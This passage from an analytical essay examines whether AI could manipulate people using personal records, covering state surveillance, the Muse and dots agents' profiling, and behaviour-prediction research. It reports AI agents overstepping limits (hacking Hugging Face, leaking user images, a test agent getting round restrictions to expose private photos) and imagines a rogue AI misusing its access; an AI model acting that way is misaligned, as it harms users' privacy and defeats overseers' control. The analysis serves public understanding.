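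A state can most easily read the records of its own citizens. Chinese law obliges companies to assist the intelligence services, and the company that runs WeChat can read the messages sent on it. The Chinese government could assemble records of people's chats, payments and movements without breaking into any systems. Amodei's essay describes a similar situation, except that an AI breaks in to get the records.

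Hackers can also steal extensive records from telephone companies. In 2024 American officials discovered that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group they tie to China's government, had got into the networks of several large US carriers. In a joint statement that November, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA said the hackers had stolen customers' call records, obtained the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied information about court-ordered wiretaps and similar requests. In December a White House official, Anne Neuberger, said the group had been able to locate millions of people and record calls at will.

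So the intruders took metadata in bulk but took content from relatively few people, apparently by choice. They were spying on officials, which requires only a short list of names, whereas influencing a society would require information about everybody. The wiretap systems that carriers maintain so that police can listen with a warrant also turned out to be useful to a foreign government. CISA responded by advising people at high risk, such as senior officials, to use only end-to-end encrypted messaging, a technology that US police forces have often complained about.

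### Personal assistants

Users themselves can bring scattered records together, and many began doing so in the autumn of 2026. Meta released Muse on 8 September, and OpenAI announced its dots on 29 September. Both are personal agents, AI systems that carry out tasks for a user over hours or days. Each runs on its own virtual machine, an isolated computer in the company's data centre, and uses the accounts that its user connects.

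Khaleej Times' *Meta launches AI agent 'Muse' that can access other apps* (2026) reports that Muse can connect to email, calendars, payments, health apps, shopping and smart-home devices. The Indian Express' *OpenAI's Dots explained* reports that dots can connect to more than 4,000 apps and sign in to websites with saved passwords, which the model does not see. When a dot has no task, it looks through connected apps for ways to be useful, though in that mode it can only read. A Google customer who wants help with a refund can give Meta access to their inbox in a minute, though Google would never give Meta the contents itself.

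Assistants also get round encryption, since a program that answers messages has to read them. Jason Aten, a columnist for *Inc.*, installed Muse on a Mac and found that it could read all his text messages, although he believed he had refused it access. A Meta executive replied that syncing messages is opt-in, so Aten must have agreed to it. Aten answered, in Engadget's *Don't let the adorable AI agents fool you*, that agreeing without knowing it would still be really bad. He has a point, because asking for consent does little to protect messages if people can give it without realising.

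Users can open Muse's working files, so what it does with its access is unusually well documented. TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) describes instructions for Muse to make hourly updates to pages about the user and the people who appear in the user's chats, messages and emails. The pages cover how people met, what they quarrel about, and the "tensions and alliances" in a social circle. Muse is also supposed to infer goals the user has never stated and note which prompts get a response. One example in its instructions is "This user responds better to short nudges after 10 PM." Meta did not dispute the findings and replied that Muse remembers what matters to people so that it can help them.

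One sister's Muse may therefore keep notes on the other sister, who never signed up. Tom's Guide's *Meta Muse can keep files on people who have never used it*, which draws on a WIRED investigation, stresses that this is not evidence of a single giant profile for each non-user. Every Muse keeps its own notes on its own machine. Meta says that it does not link information about non-users to any Meta account, store it in a way that would let the company reasonably identify them, or share Muse conversations with its advertising systems.

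If those statements hold, Muse gathers each person's records in one place but leaves the population's records spread across millions of separate places. That would be enough for an assistant to influence its own user. Influencing a society would require the assistants to coordinate, and they already have a limited way to do this. TIME found instructions for Muse agents to remove names and send general lessons back to the company, such as when nudges are most persuasive. Meta says this helps improve the product. Such lessons don't identify anyone, but they might be more useful than names to someone who wanted to influence many people.

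Meta planned to offer an encrypted version before the end of 2026 that would prevent the company from accessing a user's Muse data. It was not yet available when TIME published in October. Deleting what an assistant has learned can also be difficult. A Muse user can tell it to forget a topic or reset it completely, but a dot's user cannot delete individual memories and has to delete the whole dot, according to Engadget's *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users*. Disconnecting an app from ChatGPT leaves existing chats and memories in place, according to OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT*.

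Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said on 21 October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*. That is under 3 per cent of the two countries' population. Asianet Newsable's *Meta’s Muse Hits Over 10M Users Since Launch* reports from the same call that about a quarter of users engaged with it daily, which would be some 2.5 million people. Shopping was the most common use, followed by personal productivity and connecting services such as email and calendars, so fewer people have given Muse access to an inbox than have set up an account, perhaps far fewer. Meta has since opened Muse to adults in the UK and is building capacity for more than a billion people.

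OpenAI has not said how many people use dots. It first offered them to subscribers on its more expensive plans, and on 2 December extended them to the $20-a-month plan and to the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area. Dots could reach ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, but most of them do not pay, and OpenAI has given no date for a free version.

Rival firms can still refuse to cooperate. In September, Amazon blocked Muse from buying in its store, citing a lack of notice and worries about the safety of customers' accounts, according to Vesti.bg's *Скандал с AI асистента на Meta*. CNA reports that some employers also restrict Muse. A block like Amazon's slows an assistant down but keeps little information from it, since receipts for the user's Amazon purchases will still arrive by email.

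### An AI acting on its own

An AI system pursuing aims its developer had not given it would start with the records its job already let it read. A general chatbot can read the public web and the current conversation. An agent with access to someone's accounts can read years of correspondence, which it could misuse without stealing anything. It could also buy records from a broker if it had money, though both Muse and dots are supposed to ask before spending any.

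AI agents have already broken into computer systems and exposed private data. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* reports that in the summer of 2026 OpenAI's agents gained internet access and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it the most severe event the company had seen. Other OpenAI agents reached websites of the US Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission, but accessed only public information there. OpenAI also disclosed that its agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI takes on Meta with always-on Dots agent in enterprise AI push*. Khaleej Times reports that when Meta's staff tested Muse before release, an agent asked to identify the toys at a child's birthday party got round its restrictions and exposed someone's private iCloud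 photos.

These incidents show that agents can break into systems and expose private files without anyone telling them to. None of them involved collecting records to influence people, and 53 images are far fewer than an archive would hold. The volume of data would not stop a system that tried to build one. All the world's stored messages and email come to roughly 7,400 terabytes as plain text, which a single 10-gigabit-per-second connection could copy in about ten weeks. The harder parts would be getting into thousands of separate systems, dealing with encrypted chats one phone at a time, and doing both unnoticed. A system that took over an assistant with a hundred million users would avoid most of that work.

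### Privacy as a safeguard

If an AI needs records of particular people to manipulate them, people who keep their records private should be harder to manipulate. On this view, using encrypted messaging and refusing to connect one's inbox to an AI are not only personal preferences but also contribute slightly to AI safety.

A common argument is that most people revealed a lot about themselves in public long ago. Nearly every AI company has access to public posts, because developers train on the open web, whereas only a few firms receive a given private message. Someone who encrypts every chat but has argued on a forum under one name for ten years has put a good deal about themselves into the training data of every large model. Using several identities helps less than it used to, since software can match accounts by writing style, and few people will put up with a separate email address and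 phone number for every site.

Diminishing returns add to the pessimism. Suppose that what an AI learns about someone grows with the logarithm of the number of words it has read. Half of the average internet user's 250,000 words of stored messages and email would then yield

$$\frac{\ln 125{,}000}{\ln 250{,}000} \approx 0.94,$$

or 94 per cent of what the whole collection would. If so, a 30-year-old who starts encrypting today is protecting very little. But the logarithm is an assumption and not a measurement, and it treats all words as alike. One message about a pregnancy or a debt can matter more than the previous ten thousand. Records also go stale, because people move, fall out and change their minds, so an AI that lost sight of someone in 2026 would by 2030 know a person who no longer quite exists.

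The reply based on public posts also applies mainly to people who post. Most people post little or nothing, so nearly all records of them are private. Keeping those records closed still gives them some protection, though friends' posts may reveal some of the same information.

A more serious weakness is that each person's privacy also depends on what other people share. A woman can refuse to use any assistant and still appear in her sister's Muse. This favours rules and default settings over personal caution. Assistants with training turned off and encryption turned on by default would protect users who never change their settings, and some of their friends too.

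Privacy also protects people better against a government looking for its critics than against a persuasive chatbot, which can ask them for personal information. A user who has kept every message private for twenty years may tell a chatbot about their divorce in the first ten minutes because it seems relevant to a question about rent.

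## Learning to predict people from their records

The third premise of the archive argument is that an AI could learn to predict people from the records. This is plainly true in a loose sense, since a model that has read a lot of human writing can guess that someone who has just lost a job is probably upset. But the argument also needs the files of particular people to matter, which means that a model that has read a woman's file should predict her better than a model that knows only what people in general are like.

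### How a model learns about people

A language model acquires a general picture of people as a by-product of pretraining, because information about people helps it predict text. It can better continue "I told Dad I'd crashed the car and he" if it has learned how fathers tend to react and what sort of person writes such a post.

Developers can then post-train the model on records of choices. They write out a questionnaire or an experiment as text, show the model everything up to the point where a real participant answered, and adjust its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the participant's actual answer becomes more probable. The quantity they reduce is

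$$-\ln p(\text{answer} \mid \text{records}, \text{question}),$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the answer that the person chose. A model that gave it a probability of 0.6 scores 0.51, and one that gave it 0.1 scores 2.30, so lower is better. After enough of these adjustments, the result is a behaviour model.

The model's parameters stay fixed while people use it. To ask about a particular person, the user or the company puts that person's records into the model's context, the text it reads before answering, along with the question. ChatGPT's memory feature works in roughly this way, by keeping short notes on a user for later conversations. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 of these notes from 80 people who donated their data. Four per cent followed a recognisable request to remember something, and ChatGPT made the rest unprompted.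 About 52 per cent contained psychological information, such as a note that someone feared failure when making major career decisions, and 28 per cent contained personal data as the GDPR defines it. OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT not to save sensitive details unless users ask, but 35 per cent of the participants had notes about health.

These percentages are approximate, because another language model did the sorting, and its judgements of what counted as personal data matched those of human annotators about three-quarters of the time. About 84 per cent of the notes were based on what users had said, but an accurate note of what someone said on a bad evening may still misrepresent what that person is usually like.

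### Digital twins

Suppose a survey asks people to rate, from 0 to 100, how wrong it is to steal from a shop, and the average answer is 92. Someone who predicts 92 for everybody will usually be close without knowing anything about anyone. Person $p$'s answer to question $i$ can be split into two parts,

$$y_{pi} = m_i + d_{pi},$$

where $m_i$ is the average answer to the question and $d_{pi}$ is how far this person departs from it. General knowledge of people is enough to estimate the average. A person's own file is useful for estimating the departure, and a test that mixes the two can make a model look as if it knows individuals when it only knows the crowd.

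The most direct way to test what a file adds is to build a *digital twin*, a model that is given one real person's interview or survey answers in its context and asked to answer new questions as that person would. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) summarises the best-known case, in which Joon Sung Park and colleagues had an AI interview 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave a model the transcripts, about 6,500 words per person. On the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire, the twins had a normalised accuracy of 0.83, which is their accuracy divided by how consistently the people repeated their own answers when asked again. Models given only demographic facts, such as age and sex, scored 0.74, nine points lower. On economic games, the interview twins scored 0.66.

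Another set of digital twins, Twin-2K-500, is based on four rounds of surveys with 2,058 Americans. The twins matched about 72 per cent of people's answers, or 88 per cent after adjusting for how consistently people answered the same questions twice. These figures imply that people repeated only about 82 per cent of their own answers. No record of a person could make a model much more accurate than that, because people change their minds or tick boxes carelessly.

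These scores still combine how well a model predicts the average person with how well it predicts an individual's differences from that average. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) checked, one question at a time, whether people whose digital twins gave higher answers also gave higher answers themselves. The correlation, where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement, was about as strong as the one between height and intelligence. Detailed information did help, since the correlation was only 0.08 for twins given an empty description. An earlier study had reported a much higher correlation, but it compared answers across questions for each participant. A twin can score well on that test by reproducing views that almost everybody holds, such as that theft is worse than jaywalking.

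More recent papers report similar results. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) found that a language model's average predictions for 133 questions correlated at 0.77 with people's average answers, but that the model did poorly at predicting how each person differed from the average. Richer descriptions of the person did not solve the problem. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models could fill in personality questionnaires as a given individual would, and found that many stayed close to typical human scores. GPT-4 was the clearest exception, but only on some traits.

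The twins are bad at predicting how individuals differ from the average. This is a problem for a campaign that wants to find out which of two neighbours is wavering. It matters less if the campaign wants to know how a country will react to a tax, because it then needs only the average and may not need anyone's private file to get it.

### Chiron

Chiron is a behaviour model designed to learn average behaviour and individual differences together. Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) released it from Peking University in November, in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*. They started from Qwen3.6, an open model with 35 billion parameters, and assembled 288,307 person records, about 1.4 million decisions and 78 social science experiments for training and testing. A person record might be a set of questionnaire answers, an essay or a history of Reddit posts.

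The researchers trained Chiron on several tasks at once. In one, the model is given some of a person's questionnaire answers and has to predict the rest. Most personal writing doesn't come with a questionnaire, so the researchers made questions from the writing itself. A language model picked out statements that bloggers had made about their habits and tastes, hid a quarter of them, and turned each hidden statement into a four-option question, such as what the writer likes to do at weekends.

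Another task is measuring 109 psychological traits and states, from extraversion to anxiety. Chiron condenses a person's records into a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a direction in space. The score for trait $c$ is

$$s_c(p) = a_c \cos(\hat{h}_p - \mu,\ v_c) + b_c,$$

where $\hat{h}_p$ is the person's direction, $\mu$ is the average over everyone, and $v_c$ is the direction that the model has learned for the trait. The cosine is 1 when two directions match and −1 when they are opposite, and $a_c$ and $b_c$ put the result on the right scale. Subtracting the average leaves what is distinctive about the person.

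The remaining task concerns groups. Published experiments rarely include each participant's answers, so the researchers invented respondents whose answers matched the published averages, spreads and effects, and trained Chiron to reproduce those answers.

In tests on people it had not seen in training, Chiron predicted 50.4 per cent of withheld answers correctly, averaged over 29 domains. Three leading general models, GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, scored between 39.3 and 41.8 per cent. Random guessing on a question with five options would be right 20 per cent of the time. So Chiron is using the information it is given about people. It is still wrong about half the time, but some of those errors may be small, because predicting a 4 for someone who ticked 5 counts as wrong.

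Chiron's lead was smaller on four questionnaires that the researchers left out of the prediction training. It scored 39.1 per cent and the best of the other models 37.0 per cent, a lead of about two points, down from nearly nine. The "behaviour" being predicted is also mostly answers to questionnaires, which make up 23 of the 29 domains. Predicting whether someone will say they enjoy parties is easier than predicting whether they will go to one on Friday.

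To test its measurement of traits, the researchers had Chiron read people's writing and compared its scores with the same people's questionnaire results. The comparison covered nine qualities, including the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), depression and empathy. The average correlation was 0.39, against 0.32 to 0.35 for the general models. Squaring 0.39 gives 0.15, so Chiron's scores account for about 15 per cent of the differences between people. Put another way, suppose Chiron has to say which of two strangers is the more anxious. If scores follow the usual bell curve, the chance that it is right is

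$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin(0.39)}{\pi} \approx 0.63.$$

The general models were right 60 or 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss. Questionnaires are imperfect measures of personality, so the predictions may correlate somewhat more strongly with people's real traits than with their questionnaire scores. All the models also make people look more alike than they are, so unusual people tend to look ordinary. On the Big Five, Chiron's scores varied 57 per cent as much as people's own, and the general models' scores about 40 per cent as much.

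Chiron cut the error in predicting the size of experimental effects by 82 to 94 per cent compared with general models. Psychologists often express an effect as Cohen's $d$, the difference between two groups' averages divided by how much people within the groups vary. Across 25 effects, Chiron's average error in $d$ was 0.22, against 1.25 to 3.90 for the general models. Much of this gap arises because the participants that general models simulate give nearly identical answers, which inflates $d$. If two groups differ by half a point and people within them vary by one point, $d$ is 0.5. If the simulated people vary by only a fifth of a point, the same difference gives a $d$ of 2.5. Qwen3.6, before any of this training, had an error of 0.80, so Chiron's improvement over it is 72 per cent. By convention a $d$ of 0.2 is a small effect, so Chiron's average error is about as large as many of the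 effects that a persuader would hope to produce.

Chiron only predicts how people would fill in another form, based on what they have already disclosed. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that it does not separate lasting traits from passing states, because it treats a person's records as a single snapshot. A bad month could therefore look like a gloomy temperament. Still, it predicts these answers better than much larger general models do, and anyone can download it. Ye and colleagues write that it must not be used for covert surveillance or unauthorised profiling, but they cannot enforce this once someone has a copy.

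### Centaur and its critics

Centaur is Chiron's best-known predecessor. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) built it by training Meta's Llama 3.1, which has 70 billion parameters, on 10.7 million choices that about 60,000 people made in 160 psychological experiments. They adjusted only added parameters, equal to 0.15 per cent of the original number. Training took five days on one graphics chip.

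The researchers held back a tenth of the participants for testing. Centaur scored 0.44 on the scale, where lower is better, compared with 0.58 for the untrained Llama and 0.56 for models that psychologists had built for particular experiments. These scores mean that Centaur typically gave a probability of about 64 per cent to the choice a person made, and the others 56 or 57 per cent. The improvement also carried over to experiments outside the training data, though it was less useful in some. On a test of logical reasoning, a subject the researchers had excluded from the training data, Centaur typically gave 19 per cent to the person's answer and Llama 15 per cent.

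Critics suspect that Centaur scores well without understanding the experiments. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* raised the possibility that it exploits patterns in the sequence of choices. People often repeat their last choice, or alternate, and a model can use that habit to predict them without any information about the task. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested this on four tasks. They removed the instructions, or replaced them with an instruction always to choose the letter J. A model that followed the new instruction would have chosen J every time, but Centaur still predicted the original participants' choices, and in both conditions it beat the specialised psychological models on all four tasks. Even when given only the past choices, it beat them on two of the four.

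Ignoring the instruction to choose J isn't obviously a failure, because Centaur is meant to predict what people did, and those people never received that instruction. The context-free result is harder to excuse, but Centaur did best with the full text in every task, so it was using some of the content. In Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, a researcher named Burr said that the results did not refute the broader programme but did shift the burden of proof.

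Two later papers bear on whether Centaur predicts people's choices only from patterns in their earlier choices. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained smaller models on Centaur's data and then replaced the details of what participants saw and won with placeholders, leaving the past choices intact. The models lost about three-quarters of what they had gained from training and fell below chance. If choice patterns alone had been enough, the placeholders should have done little harm. Lehmen, Wyrich and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition*, tested Centaur on nine studies of how programmers read code, a task far from anything in its training data. Centaur matched the programmers' answers better than Llama did and relied less on their earlier responses. The shortcut therefore seems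 to explain part of Centaur's performance, but not most of it.

A different criticism has held up better. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes predicting someone's next choice from producing a whole course of behaviour. In one task, a player chooses repeatedly between two options, one of which pays out 80 per cent of the time and the other 20. Halfway through, the odds swap without warning. People notice after several rounds and switch. A rule that predicts people will repeat their last choice is right in nearly every round and misses only the switch, but it may never switch when it plays by itself. Centaur predicted choices well in this task, but when it played alone it adapted only weakly, and in some runs it never changed its choice.

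Binz and colleagues had run similar tests and reported that Centaur behaved much like people. On a task that both groups used, they found that Centaur earned about as much as human players and explored in a similar way, while Namazova and colleagues found that it failed to explore more when it had more rounds left. Matching people's overall winnings is probably the easier test. The round on which a person changes course matters most for influence, and a model can get that round wrong and still have an excellent average score.

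### What more records would add

Training a behaviour model doesn't require an enormous computer, and past a point, more data of the same kind adds little. Oh and Gobet's models had between 135 million and 14 billion parameters, and each took between 3 and 49 hours to train on one chip. For new participants in familiar experiments, a model with 0.6 billion parameters could match Centaur, which has 70 billion. Each doubling of the training data helped less than the one before. In unfamiliar experiments, however, the largest model in each family was clearly the best.

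A company with a billion chat logs might therefore gain less from the second half-billion than from a few thousand records of situations that were new to its model. This is only a guess about the wider archive, because the experiments are much tidier than chat logs. If it is right, the archive is less useful for learning about people in general than its size suggests, though a particular person's private records could still help to predict that person.

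*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 models on 12 tasks, mostly with data from economic games and personality questionnaires. It tested whether each model predicted individuals correctly and whether its predictions for many people had the same spread as the real answers. General models, led by Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5, tended to predict individuals better but made the population too uniform. Models specially trained on behaviour kept the variety but often did worse on individuals. A planner who relied on a general model might therefore expect far fewer dissenters than there are.

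Huang and colleagues improved both results by training on more varied data, so the trade-off does not look permanent. Chiron also beat general models on both measures, though its developers ran those tests.

### Personality from likes, posts and chats

Psychologists were inferring personality from online records long before chatbots. In 2015 Wu Youyou, Michal Kosinski and David Stillwell reported that a statistical model's personality judgements, based on people's Facebook Likes, correlated at 0.56 with those people's own questionnaire answers, compared with 0.49 for their friends' judgements. The model's correlation is well above Chiron's 0.39, but the tests differ because the model learned from a single platform and Chiron read text from several sources. The comparison suggests that clicks can reveal at least as much as writing, even though they take little effort and people rarely think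 of them as self-description.

The data came from myPersonality, an app that gave Facebook users real psychological tests and invited them to donate their profiles. *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users* (2023) used the same source to show that a general chatbot could attempt to infer personality without special training. The researchers gave ChatGPT each user's last 200 status updates in batches of 20, asked it to rate the writer on the Big Five, and averaged the ratings.

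Ordinary chatbot conversations reveal less. Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026), in *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, collected 62,090 chats from 668 ChatGPT users and trained a small language model to sort the users into three levels on each personality trait. In *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds*, Desmarais (2026) reports that the model's best accuracy was 61 per cent. Guessing would get 33 per cent if the three levels were equally common, and the researchers say only that the model beat chance "in multiple cases". It did best on agreeableness and emotional stability, did poorly on conscientiousness, and improved with longer histories.

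The largest gain the ETH Zurich researchers highlight was for extraversion, where conversations about relationships and personal reflection made the model 44 per cent more accurate than the baseline. Such conversations are only a small part of what people use ChatGPT for, so most of a typical chat history may be of little use for judging how outgoing the user is. The researchers consider the risk to any one person quite small but the risk at large scale major, because even slightly accurate predictions about millions of people could help a propagandist.

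A chatbot estimates personality much better when it asks questions to learn about the user. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (2024), people talked to versions of ChatGPT with different instructions, which then estimated their Big Five scores. The average correlation with people's own reports was 0.13 when the chatbot behaved like an ordinary assistant and 0.44 when it was instructed to find out about the user's personality. The second figure is higher than Chiron's average from written records, but the two results come from different people and different tests, so the ranking is uncertain. Still, a single conversation aimed at learning someone's personality seems to be at least as informative as a large amount of their old text, which weakens the case that an AI needs an archive to learn what someone is like.

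Models also guess basic facts about people, often by stereotype. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) took the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan and removed the messages in which users described themselves. A language model still scored 0.86 out of 1 at inferring people's country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age group. The first 5 per cent of a history held most of the information about country and gender.

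The model treated technical subjects as a sign of a man and fluent English as a sign of an American. As a result, it misclassified half of the women as men and about half of the Pakistanis as people from elsewhere, and it did not correctly identify any user aged 45 or over. It was good at recognising people who fit these patterns but consistently misclassified others. A government that used such a model to find its critics would miss some and accuse people who had done nothing, and most of the errors would affect the same groups.

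### Predicting the course of a life

Questionnaire answers and personality scores describe people as they are now. Researchers have also tried to predict what will happen to people years later, with limited success. In the Fragile Families Challenge, 160 teams used data from a long-running study of American children born around 2000. The teams had 12,942 pieces of information about each family, collected from the child's birth to age nine, and one task was to predict the child's school grades at fifteen (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2024, *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*). *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* lists eviction, layoff and job training among the other outcomes to be predicted.

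The best prediction of grades had an $R^2$ of 0.19, where 0 is no better than predicting the average for every child and 1 is perfect. Since $\sqrt{1 - 0.19} = 0.9$, the best team's typical error was only 10 per cent smaller than that baseline's. The other five outcomes were also hard to predict.

Lundberg and colleagues split the error into two parts:

$$E\big[(Y - \hat{f}(X))^2\big] = E\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid X)\big] + E\big[(\hat{f}(X) - E[Y \mid X])^2\big].$$

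Here $X$ is what the researchers know about a child, $Y$ is the grade and $\hat{f}(X)$ is the prediction. The last term is learning error, which better algorithms or more children in the study can reduce. The term before it is irreducible error, which arises because children who look identical in the data later get different grades. No algorithm can tell these children apart without new information.

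The researchers interviewed 40 of the families to find out where that error came from. Bella had a settled childhood, but after the last survey her father died, her mother became depressed and her grades fell. Charles attended an online school and for one term worked in the basement, where he played video games. The best algorithm had predicted a grade average of 3.15 on a four-point scale, but he got 1.75. Hennessey had said in the survey that she was "not very close" to her mother, the most negative answer available, but they fought physically and her mother sometimes called the police.

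A fuller archive would have helped with some of these children. Hennessey's messages would probably have shown what a four-option question could not. Charles's gaming log would have revealed the problem as it happened, but not six years in advance. Nothing recorded before Bella was nine could have shown that her father was about to die. More records and better AI can therefore reduce both kinds of error, but some error will remain in predictions made years ahead. A persuader usually needs to predict how someone will react this week, which leaves less time for a death or a new basement to change the outcome.

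The Challenge had only 2,121 children to learn from, and national registers are far larger. *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives* (2023) describes life2vec, a model that treats the events in Danish people's records much as a language model treats words in a sentence. It predicted early death about 11 per cent better than previous methods, and also predicted aspects of personality. Better data and methods brought a real improvement, but death depends partly on age and illness, which registers record well.

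Births have proved harder to predict. *The Book of Life approach* (2025) turned Dutch registry records into written life stories for a language model, as part of a challenge to predict who would have a child. The researchers had far more data than they had the computing power to use, so the attempt didn't show how well such a model could do. *Births are difficult to predict* (2026) reported that the difficulty remains even with detailed surveys and registers covering a full population. Having a child is usually a decision, and often two people have not yet made it when the records end.

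### The person without records

Someone who avoids phones, chatbots and social media may still be predictable from their friends' records. Bagrow, Liu and Mitchell (2017), in *Information flow reveals prediction limits in online social activity*, collected about 31 million posts from 927 Twitter users and the 15 people each of them mentioned most. They calculated how much information the friends' earlier posts contained about what the user would write next.

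The researchers measured how predictable users' posts were by their entropy, the average uncertainty about the next word. A typical user had an entropy of about 6.6 bits, equivalent to choosing among $2^{6.6} \approx 97$ equally likely words, out of a vocabulary of about 5,000. From the entropy they calculated that the best possible method could guess the next word from the user's own past posts with an average accuracy of 53 per cent. The posts of eight or nine friends, without any of the user's own, allowed about the same accuracy. Extending the trend to more friends gave a limit of about 61 per cent from friends alone and 64 per cent from the friends and the user together. Even if someone had deleted their account, their friends' posts could therefore provide 95 per cent of the achievable accuracy.

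That figure overstates what friends reveal, because much of the accuracy comes from knowing English and the day's news. When Bagrow and colleagues replaced the friends with unrelated users, or with random posts from the same times, the limit was still 51 per cent. Friends add 9.6 percentage points to that baseline, out of a possible 12.8. They therefore still provide about three-quarters of what is specific to the person and their circle, even when the person has said nothing.

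The method also gives only an upper limit on accuracy, and the researchers did not build a model that reached it. Correctly predicting a common word such as "the" doesn't reveal a person's politics. The researchers also identified each user's friends from the user's own posts, which isn't possible for a person without an account. That person's friends could instead be identified from phones that have the person's number saved, or from the notes that a sister's Muse keeps on her family.

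Records of strangers can also help predict what a person will do. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) describes a later study by Chen and colleagues, who compared a person's friends with strangers who had visited the same places. As they added more friends, the highest possible accuracy approached what the person's own history would allow, about 47 per cent. Strangers were less informative, but a large number of them could provide more information than a few friends. The kind of location records that data brokers sell would be enough to find such strangers.

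Friends and neighbours best reveal the things a person shares with them, such as a dialect, a football team or a usual way of voting. Suppose a woman with no online accounts comes from a devout family and has privately stopped believing. From her relatives' messages, a model would predict with some confidence that she still believes.

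## What the research literature adds

Academic articles make up only about 0.05 per cent of the written record, but they may be the most useful part for someone who wants to influence people. They report what happened when researchers deliberately changed something and kept a comparison group, whereas most messages only record everyday life.

A million old charity appeals, for example, would not reliably show whether mentioning a deadline brings in more money, for the same reason that a library's records cannot show whether its reminders work. An experiment that mentioned a deadline to a randomly chosen half of 2,000 donors would answer the question better, and a paper reporting it would give the wording, the size of the effect and a margin of error in a few pages. Papers often express effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much people ordinarily differ, so that readers can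 compare an effect on donations with an effect on voting.

The pretraining data of language models includes much of this literature, though perhaps not paywalled papers. A model that has learned the right lessons from it should be able to predict the results of experiments it has never seen.

### Forecasting seventy experiments

The best-known test of this is *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026). It covers 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 119,330 participants and 469 treatment effects. The original researchers had preregistered all of them, meaning they filed their plans in advance, which makes it harder to hide unwelcome results.

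Ashokkumar and colleagues gave GPT-4 a description of an imaginary American, the text that participants in one condition had read, and the question they had answered, then asked how this person would respond. They repeated this for a representative range of imaginary people in each condition and took the difference between the conditions' average responses as the forecast effect.

The forecasts correlated strongly with the real effects. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an early version of the work that Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues circulated in 2024, reported a correlation of 0.85. In the final version, GPT-4 was about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of human volunteers.

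Memory of published results cannot be the main reason GPT-4 did well. The correlation remained high when the researchers looked separately at studies that had not been published or posted online by the time GPT-4's training data ended. GPT-4 may have known of similar earlier experiments, but applying old results to new cases is what a persuader would want from the literature.

GPT-4 had no records of the participants, so the result is direct evidence that an AI can predict a population's average reaction without seeing people's private files.

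### Right order, wrong size

A high correlation means GPT-4 could distinguish stronger treatments from weaker ones, but it could still be wrong about how strong they were. Steve Bickley, of Queensland University of Technology, writes that the predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones.

Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, applied a stricter test to the same forecasts. GPT-4's correlation was 0.81 on the 156 comparisons that the original researchers had made hypotheses about. They counted a forecast as a match if it was within 0.20 SD of the human result, after allowing for uncertainty in both. GPT-4 matched on 58 comparisons. Forecasting zero effect every time would have matched on 72, because so many of the real effects were close to zero. On the 84 comparisons where a forecast of zero would not have matched, GPT-4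 matched 16, while a model that ignored the treatments would have matched one or two by chance. GPT-4 had therefore learned something about what influences people, but its estimates of effect size were poor.

The exaggeration turns out to be easy to correct. Let $S$ be the proportion by which a set of forecasts reduces the squared error, compared with forecasting zero every time. If $r$ is the correlation between forecasts and real effects, and $k$ is the typical size of the forecasts divided by the typical size of the real effects, then, with everything measured from zero,

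$$S = 2rk - k^2.$$

GPT-4's raw forecasts scored 0.10. With $r = 0.81$, that implies a $k$ of about 1.56, so the forecasts were too spread out. Shrinking them all by the same factor lowers $k$ without changing $r$, and can raise the score to at most $r^2$, or 0.66. Shao and colleagues got 0.66 when they rescaled each study's forecasts using the results of the other studies. A persuader with results from some past experiments could do the same.

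Cui, Li and Zhou (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, found exaggeration in other models too. They reran 156 experiments from psychology and management journals with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3 in place of the participants. In these experiments, people read about an invented situation and say how they would react. The researchers checked whether the models reproduced the original *statistically significant* results. By convention, a result is statistically significant if chance would produce it less than 5 per cent of the time when the treatment does nothing.

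The models reproduced 73 to 81 per cent of the main effects but only 46 to 63 per cent of the interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another. For example, an apology might work better from a manager than from a colleague. This weakness matters for anyone who hopes to send different messages to different people, because a message working better on some people than on others is an interaction.

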